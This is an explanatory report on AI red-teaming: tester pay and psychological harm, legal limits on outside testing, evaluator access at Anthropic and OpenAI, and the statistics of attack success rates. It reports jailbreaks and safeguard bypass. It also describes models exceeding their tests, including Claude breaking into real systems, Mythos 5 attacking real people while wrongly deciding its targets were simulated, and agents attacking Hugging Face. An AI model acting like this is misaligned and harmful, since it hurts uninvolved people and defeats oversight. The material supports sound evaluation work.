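*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity, describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. They train and test AI for large companies, usually through contractors, though most are not specifically red teamers. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Just 23% had health insurance through their employer,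 which can determine whether someone in the United States can afford a therapist.

| Type of worker | Pay | Security |
|---|---|---|
| In-house red teamer | Salary | Usually a permanent job |
| Outside expert on GPT-4 | About $100 an hour for most of those interviewed | A project of several months |
| US data worker | Median of $15 an hour | Often no guaranteed hours |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | Mostly $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations | One small task at a time |
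| Volunteer | Usually none | No job to lose |

The union represents some of these workers and has an interest in publicising bad conditions. But AFP (2025) also reports that most people who refine data for AI can lose their work from one day to the next. Gillespie and colleagues argue that outsourcing makes such problems harder to correct. When a developer divides a job among contractors in several countries, it is difficult to trace who did the work and which labour laws protect them.

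Job insecurity can also make psychological harm worse. A contractor who fears losing the next assignment has a reason to accept a disturbing task and keep quiet about its effects. Confidentiality agreements may discourage the contractor from describing the work to friends or a union.

### From Kenya to Ireland

The best-known case of this kind involved labellers. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label text about subjects such as child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. Sama's workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama said this rate also had to cover its other costs. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a program to detect such material, and that program helped make ChatGPT less toxic.

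All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama said they could see counsellors individually or in groups, but the workers said the sessions were unhelpful and hard to attend because of pressure to be productive. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

These workers sorted existing passages into categories and, unlike red teamers, never had to pretend to want what they read. Their exposure was much the same, and they probably saw more disturbing text in a shift than many red teamers do, because they didn't have to spend time devising attacks.

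Data annotators at Covalen, an Irish company that works for Meta, do both kinds of work. They check the output of Meta's models against the company's rules, and sometimes write elaborate prompts to get past the safeguards. One told WIRED, in *‘It’s Undignified’*, about having to "spend days on end pretending to be suicidal". The Journal Investigates, an Irish news outlet, reports that others spent entire shifts playing paedophiles looking for material about child sexual abuse. A former annotator told the Irish Examiner, in *'AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online'*, that the job required people to "think like a predator".

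Covalen's workers also tested chatbots made by Meta's competitors. They created accounts for imaginary teenagers, sent prompts and pictures, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, completed in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, according to eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*. Meta defended the project as a way to compare the safety of different chatbots.

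The Next Web reports in *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* that former contractors found the work alarming, and one said colleagues feared they might be creating or keeping child abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples thought the material did not qualify. Contractors worried about breaking the law still need a clear answer before the work starts, and counselling afterwards is a poor substitute for one.

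More than 100 Covalen employees have joined a trade union. Their complaints included the strain of sensitive content and "wellness" breaks of inconsistent length. WIRED later reported that more than 700 of the company's staff, including about 500 annotators, could lose their jobs. Some workers believed they had been training the AI that would replace them.

### Remedies from other professions

Pendse and colleagues look to jobs with similar demands for ways to protect red teamers. Actors use "de-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind. A red teamer who plays a villain could use a separate computer profile and username for the role, log out at the end of the session, and think of the villain as a different person. Colleagues would then hold a debriefing to discuss how the role felt as well as which attacks worked. This might help a tester see that guilt or disgust is a common reaction.

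Other proposals come from several professions:

- Conflict photographers learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more, and limit their exposure to disturbing images as if it were radiation.
- Managers of social workers vary their caseloads, and a red team's manager could likewise rotate testers between subjects.
- Content moderators make images smaller or turn off the sound.
- News organisations employ people who know the job and can direct distressed colleagues to help.

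Pendse and colleagues also suggest a professional body, similar to the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that could negotiate time for debriefing and help contractors get health insurance. They point out that confidentiality agreements may cover the flaws testers find but not how the testers feel, so people from different companies might be able to support one another. Testers would still need clear written permission to do this, since few contractors would risk their jobs on their own reading of an agreement.

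Developers and their suppliers describe some safeguards. OpenAI's white paper on external red-teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. The data company Scale told AFP that it warns people about disturbing subjects, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. It also said it pays at least the local minimum wage. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft's testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content and need support.

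Red teamers don't always use the support they are offered. All the respondents to the *AURA* survey said they could get professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. One interviewee said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors", meaning staff of outside suppliers. Gillespie and colleagues criticise the organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event for concluding that it was safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists. Some participants may have been embarrassed to ask for help.

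### Do the safeguards work?

None of these studies compared red teamers who had a particular safeguard with similar red teamers who did not. Zhang and colleagues asked workers which forms of support they found useful. Kim and colleagues provided a meditation break, but only after participants had completed the second questionnaire, so its effect is unknown. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that practitioners felt more psychological distance when they wrote prompts through a third-person character instead of in the first person. It presents the technique as a promising idea for protecting testers but doesn't show that it reduces distress.

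The closest evidence comes from content moderators. In a study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to their coworkers were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not significantly less distressed than others. The most distressed moderators may be the most likely to use these services, which would hide any benefit. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a company can solve the problem by providing a hotline.

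A large developer could test de-roling fairly cheaply by randomly assigning half of its testers to a ten-minute de-roling routine after each session and comparing both groups' sleep and distress over several months. An outside researcher should keep the testers' individual answers, because Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring workers' well-being can turn into surveillance. They add that bad results could expose an employer to legal claims, which may be one reason companies have little incentive to run such a study.

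### Enjoyment and automation

Nothing in the evidence suggests that red-teaming harms everyone who does it. Many of the volunteers who attacked ChatGPT in its first weeks did so for fun, and they could choose a silly target and stop whenever they liked. An annotator who has to play a suicidal person for an entire shift has much less freedom, even if the prompts are similar.

Machines could take over some of the worst repetition, leaving people with fewer abusive requests to invent and fewer replies to read. But Pendse and colleagues expect people will keep the cases that machines handle badly, which may be more disturbing than the average case today. Gillespie and colleagues fear companies will spend less on protecting the few workers who remain, because their work will be even less visible.

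Automation also depends on people doing the work first. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees called this a chicken-and-egg problem, since someone has to label harmful material before a program can learn to recognise it.

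## How free are outside testers to examine a model and report on it?

Some testers sign confidentiality agreements that keep them from discussing their work, which also limits what everyone else learns about the models. Outsiders who attack a public chatbot without asking the developer can publish the results, though they may lose their accounts. If the developer invites them, they may see an unreleased model and internal documents, but the developer usually has some control over what they publish.

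### Testing without permission

Chatbot terms of use usually forbid users to get around the safeguards. A red teamer who gets around them to warn others breaks the same rule as a criminal, and the company may suspend both accounts. Marcus and Southen (2024) describe such a case in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. Southen, a film artist, had shown that the image generator Midjourney would produce close copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and again when he opened another account.

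It is unclear when a test that breaks a company's rules also breaks American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids using a computer without authorisation, and lawyers disagree about when breaking a website's rules amounts to that. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and testing a model for racist answers may not count as security research.

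In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on generative AI from the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office had advised against the exemption, mainly because the difficulties came from companies' control over researchers' accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. That is probably right for most testers, since few are likely to end up in court, while a suspended account stops their research immediately.

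### Safe harbours and flaw reports

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow stated rules for disclosing what they find (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

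Several developers already had legal safe harbours for people who reported ordinary security flaws. But some kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so they could withdraw protection from someone whose findings embarrassed them.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a trusted body such as a university could vouch for researchers before they start, or that companies could offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend. Vouching would work well for academics but badly for hobbyists with no institution to vouch for them. Anyone could appeal, but only after losing access.

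A year later, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned to what happens once a tester has found something. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* makes three proposals:

- a standard report form, which asks for the system's version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it breaks and the people it might harm
- disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them
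- shared infrastructure for passing a report to every company it concerns

The third proposal, a coordinating centre, addresses a problem that a single company can't solve, because a jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on others. In the pharmacy example, a customer who noticed the bad advice about the sachet might write to the pharmacy and not think of telling the developer. The centre could alert both, along with other companies whose chatbots discuss medicines. It would also hold a large collection of working attacks, so it would need very good security.

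Developers have adopted parts of this. By the time the first paper appeared, OpenAI had extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering invited testers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous subjects. But companies pay bounties only for the failures they have asked about, so Anthropic's program would have paid nothing for a finding like Roya Pakzad's about Farsi.

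The broadest commitment is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, whether by suing them or by cutting off their access. They also promise not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. These promises mainly protect evaluators a developer has accepted, so hobbyists still depend on each company's own policy.

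### What invited testers get to see

The terms of an invitation determine which version of a model testers can use, how long they have with it, and how much they learn about the company. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators who want to know whether a developer would notice its model misbehaving need to see the developer's monitoring, and they can't learn much about that by questioning the model.

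In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The programme OpenAI announced in November places staff from four organisations inside the company as "embedded assessors", with access to some internal models and training processes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages.

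Apollo, one of the four, said its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with employees who contact them but whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. This could discourage some of the most useful conversations, since an employee who thinks the company rushed a test may not want to say so with the company involved. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

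Anthropic had announced its own arrangement a month earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which describes employee-like access for a team from METR. According to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members. They have company computers, a place to work and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. The lack of a veto is a significant change from the terms of METR's earlier work.

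### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

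Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company thought its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned.

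Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described it as relatively lightweight. The new employee-like access didn't apply because they had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced that access. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

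The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This reason is less comforting than Anthropic's because it will stop applying as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

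Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version now have METR's warning, but they still can't see the examples and judge for themselves.

Two weeks later, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR saw between 12 August and 29 October.

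| | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Research-speed assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report, test scores for unreleased models, training data on progress, interviews with researchers |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto or redact | To redact non-public information and decline requests |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
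| Main conclusion | Risk was low, but the report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before |

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions in the second investigation. The access exceeded its expectations, but it neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic had agreed that METR could disclose whether it had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. So readers know where the gaps are, although METR acknowledged that they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

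The private evidence changed how Anthropic's public claim could be read. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the internal report gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR used figures in the internal report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July.

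The two investigations suggest that deeper access doesn't necessarily mean the public learns more. An evaluator who sees only a report may learn little that the company wants to keep secret, but training records reveal much more, so the company has more reason to redact.

Anthropic found a serious mistake simply by preparing material for outsiders. It had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and had disclosed three. While assembling records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

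### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. One of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it has an interest in Anthropic's success.

Every source of funding for outside testers has some disadvantage. A developer that pays for a test can choose another firm next time. Donations make this less of a problem for METR. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Taxpayers fund the British AI Security Institute, which still has to ask developers for early access. *This is how evaluators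 test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report from September 2026, described widespread questions about the field's independence and the state of its science as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with evaluators.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

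Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors have more authority, because a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. Still, METR doesn't appear to be a captured evaluator. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how strong the evidence was while Anthropic still had the right to veto the review. Friendships may make METR more charitable than a stranger would be, but may also help it get information. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without seeing more of the evidence.

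Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a related argument that would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accounting has settled rules, but the study of whether humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods, and companies don't make standardised claims for an auditor to check. If evaluators keep their evidence and judgements private, other researchers can't find the mistakes or develop better standards.

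### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached some data in the sales, human resources and IT systems, including meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said the agents had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or its model weights. It also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had closed off the access the same day.

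Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

Cathedral was testing a company's security, not trying to make Claude misbehave, and the case for requiring permission is much stronger for this kind of test. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot at home usually sees only the chatbot's answers, whereas Cathedral's agents reached information about employees and customers who had not agreed to take part. A safe harbour for testing models could exclude such intrusions and still protect nearly all the testing described so far. But the dispute shows why Longpre and colleagues didn't want the company under test to be the only judge of good faith.

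### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main law in force is the EU's AI Act. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and document the results, but not to use outside testers. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice also agree to have independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

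Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand the access they need, so those experts would have legal backing that METR lacks.

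No U.S. federal law gives outsiders a right to test models. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-team results, but it didn't require outsiders to do the testing. A California law passed in 2025 makes large developers publish how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, even if none did. Several companies, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

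Three proposals in Congress would go further, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
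| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

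### Weighing the developers' reasons

Developers worry that every outsider with access gives attackers another way in. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it called both near-misses.

Tests can also cause harm. The British institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model did things outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. In the four other cases that Anthropic disclosed, an outside partner had built the tests and connected them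 to the internet by mistake.

These are good reasons to control how outsiders test, but weaker reasons to keep them away, because developers have the same problems. Cathedral got into Anthropic, and OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. Having METR's team work on Anthropic's computers reduces the risk of theft without limiting what the team can examine, and a sealed network would have prevented most of the harm from the hacking tests.

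Some jailbreaks can expose dangerous information, which is a good reason to keep their wording secret, but the public can still learn that a jailbreak exists, how often it works and whether the developer has fixed it. A time limit, such as the code's 30 business days, also gives the developer a reason to start fixing it.

Trade secrecy is the hardest reason to assess. Anthropic said it redacted the November assessment to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason may be sincere, since Anthropic has called for the industry to slow down and details of its methods could speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over competitors, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI note that intellectual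 property or legal considerations may make outside testing impractical altogether.

A public body bound by secrecy, rather than the company, could decide which details would really help a rival. This would not satisfy Cotra, who wants other researchers to see the evidence, but it would stop a developer from using trade secrecy to hide an embarrassing result.

OpenAI's concern that early testers might gain an advantage in their own research or business is easier to address. Developers can ask testers to declare their interests and to wait until release before using what they learned. Neither condition requires developers to approve testers' conclusions.

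## What can a red team's findings show about a model?

Even testers with full access and freedom to publish can draw only limited conclusions from attacking a model. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once, that shows it can do so, provided that the record is accurate and someone qualified has checked the dose. If testers try for a week to get such an answer and fail, the chatbot may be safe, or the testers may not have found the right question. CSET says that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there isn't one. A company that promises to red-team a model for safety is promising to look for problems, but many people will take this to mean that the model will be safe afterwards.

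### The arithmetic of rare failures

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The model gave a dangerous answer to the pharmacy's message about the cold and flu sachet in seven of 20 conversations, a rate of 35%.

An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even with a much lower success rate, as with the one-in-1,000 attack described earlier. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63).

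Now suppose the pharmacy picks 300 questions at random from all those its customers ask, and the chatbot answers every one safely. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 safe answers would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The pharmacy can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* random trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*.

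Three hundred random trials give little reassurance about a popular product. They have only about a 3% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses (1 − 0.9999<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.03). With a million daily uses, that failure would occur about 100 times a day. Testers would need about 30,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence of treatments' harms, warns against concluding that a drug is safe because a trial found no harm. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Thoroughness also matters when testing a chatbot, since a grader who can't recognise a wrong dose in its answer will report no failures.

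Testers can learn more from a small set of questions by asking each one many times. A question might get one dangerous answer in 1,000 tries, so asking it once would almost certainly make it look harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that each question would produce a bad answer in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Much of the risk in a widely used product comes from the few questions with the highest chances, so they tried to predict how high those chances would get as people asked more questions.

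They found that if the highest chance is written as 10<sup>−*k*</sup>, *k* shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions gets a dangerous answer 0.1% of the time (*k* = 3), and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one 1% of the time (*k* = 2). Since *k* fell by a third, the method predicts that it will fall by another third, to 1.33, for the riskiest of 10,000 questions, which is a chance of about 4.6%. For the riskiest of 100,000, it predicts about 13%.

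Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their tests, forecasts of the highest chance were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble later ones and that attackers don't adapt when the model refuses.

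### Testers don't search at random

Red teamers break both of these assumptions on purpose. They ask questions they expect to cause trouble, and they change their approach after each answer. So, as at DEF CON, their success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will see a failure.

It doesn't reliably predict how an attacker will do either. The 63% figure is based on the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects another. Trying one bad idea 100 times teaches a tester little more than trying it a few times, while a tester who learns from each refusal may have a much better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

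The rule of three fails for a similar reason. If an expert makes 300 deliberate attempts and none succeeds, we can't conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, because the attempts aren't a random sample. They may be better evidence of safety than 300 random questions, since the expert concentrated on likely weak points. But if all 300 were in English, they show very little about how the model responds in Farsi.

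When a tester repeats exactly the same message in new conversations, as the pharmacy's tester did, the sums do give the failure rate for that message in that version of the system.

When red teamers search deliberately for a failure, the effort they need to find one is often more informative than their success rate. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the institute's red teamers needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models. In a later generation, they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

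A safeguard that takes experts several hours to break may deter a bored teenager but not a criminal gang. The time also depends on the experts' skill and tools, and it stops being a useful measure once somebody publishes a working method.

### Comparing success rates

Companies and researchers often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack is better than an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many of these comparisons are unsound. One reason is that the published rate is often the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once, so a researcher can raise it just by trying each request more times.

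The paper's main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. For each request, the new attack produced eight answers at each of 49 settings that control how a model chooses its words, then used a program to pick the most promising of the 392. The established attack got one answer per request. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. These figures therefore don't show that the new attack is better, though it may be.

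The researchers also tested repeating plain requests without any jailbreak technique. They sent each of 160 requests 50 times to a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had used the same requests and about as many tries to test 17 jailbreaks. The best reached 88% on Llama 2, but most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but anyone who presents a new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

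A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look safer. Suppose both models really give harmful answers half the time, and an automated judge is right about 80% of each model's answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

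For model B, the reported rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. In a similar real case, one group of researchers noticed that their judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

CSET suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards to measure how much they contribute. It also suggests measuring how much testers have to change a successful prompt before it works on a new version of the model. Both comparisons are easier to interpret than a ranking of models that different teams tested in different ways.

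### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Red-teaming exercises vary in more than their success rates. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined published accounts of six exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. Five exercises tested company models: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's first two Claude models. The sixth was the 2023 event at DEF CON.

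| | What Feffer and colleagues found in the six exercises |
|---|---|
| Aims | Some looked for a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general |
| Testers | Chosen experts, crowds or other language models |
| Access and time | Crowds had about 30 to 50 minutes per task; experts had more time, and some could use versions without safeguards |
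| Reporting | Three exercises published examples of harmful behaviour, and one of these released all its attacks; none gave its full cost |

These choices affected what the testers found. Crowds with little time tended to keep to subjects where an attack worked quickly, so harder subjects might go untested. Some research papers assumed that attackers could only type prompts, while others assumed that they could tamper with a model's training data.

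All six exercises found problems, but none led a developer to withhold a model. This may have been reasonable if the developers fixed the problems. However, the published accounts often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had.

The study's subtitle is "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues say that red-teaming comes close to theatre when it is presented as a cure for every risk or used to quiet regulators' concerns, but they don't apply the term to all red-teaming. A company could say it had red-teamed a model without revealing what the testers looked for or whether anyone had acted on the results.

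As a remedy, they propose questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. These cover the model version, the threat model, the team's make-up, resources and instructions, and who is responsible for repairs. They also want developers to use audits and other methods alongside red-teaming. Some companies with red-teaming experience have also asked NIST for more guidance in public comments.

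The charge of theatre is a fair criticism of how companies and politicians talked about red-teaming in 2023. It is weaker as a criticism of the testing itself, because Feffer and colleagues could see only what companies had published. They accept that companies may do effective work in private. They also had not yet tried out their proposed list of questions with red teams.

Defenders of loosely structured testing can reply that nobody can write a precise test for a failure nobody has thought of. Ahmad and colleagues say outside testers are particularly useful when a system is so new that there is no reliable benchmark and developers don't yet know what a good one would measure. Their example is GPT-4o's occasional imitation of the user's voice. An ordinary test of whether a model understands speech would not have covered this, but OpenAI could build a test for it once testers had noticed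 it.

Feffer and colleagues largely agree. In all six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to the claim that a model must be safe because people have explored it.

An accidental discovery can also become stronger evidence if researchers follow it up. The British institute's hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 was meant to measure the model's abilities, but the model attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked again, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave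 similar results.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its arguments were invalid. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. This seems right, since a model that wrongly decides its targets are imaginary could make the same mistake outside a test.

### What does a single finding mean?

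Even a finding that testers can reproduce may be hard to interpret, because people disagree about what is harmful. The 160 requests sent to Llama 2 were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers who ran the repeated-request experiment checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They thought answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list may only show that a model answers reasonable questions.

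Several practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had similar trouble. One worked in a foreign country and couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Another asked a model in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would damage their eyesight. The English answer was a harsh warning that it would inevitably ruin their vision, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged them to keep using the phone.

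Feffer and colleagues found that 69 of the 104 papers they reviewed dealt only with disputed risks, such as hate speech, and just 19 dealt only with risks they thought everyone would reject, such as leaking private information. They want researchers to pay more attention to the second group. But hate speech can badly hurt people even if they disagree about its definition, so a better response is to state the definition and say who chose it.

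Some findings can't be repeated. Practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about attacks that worked once but not again, which they weren't sure whether to count. A model's rare failures still count, but the report has to give the number of tries. Without the prompt's exact wording, the settings and the model version, nobody else can distinguish a rare failure from an error in the record.

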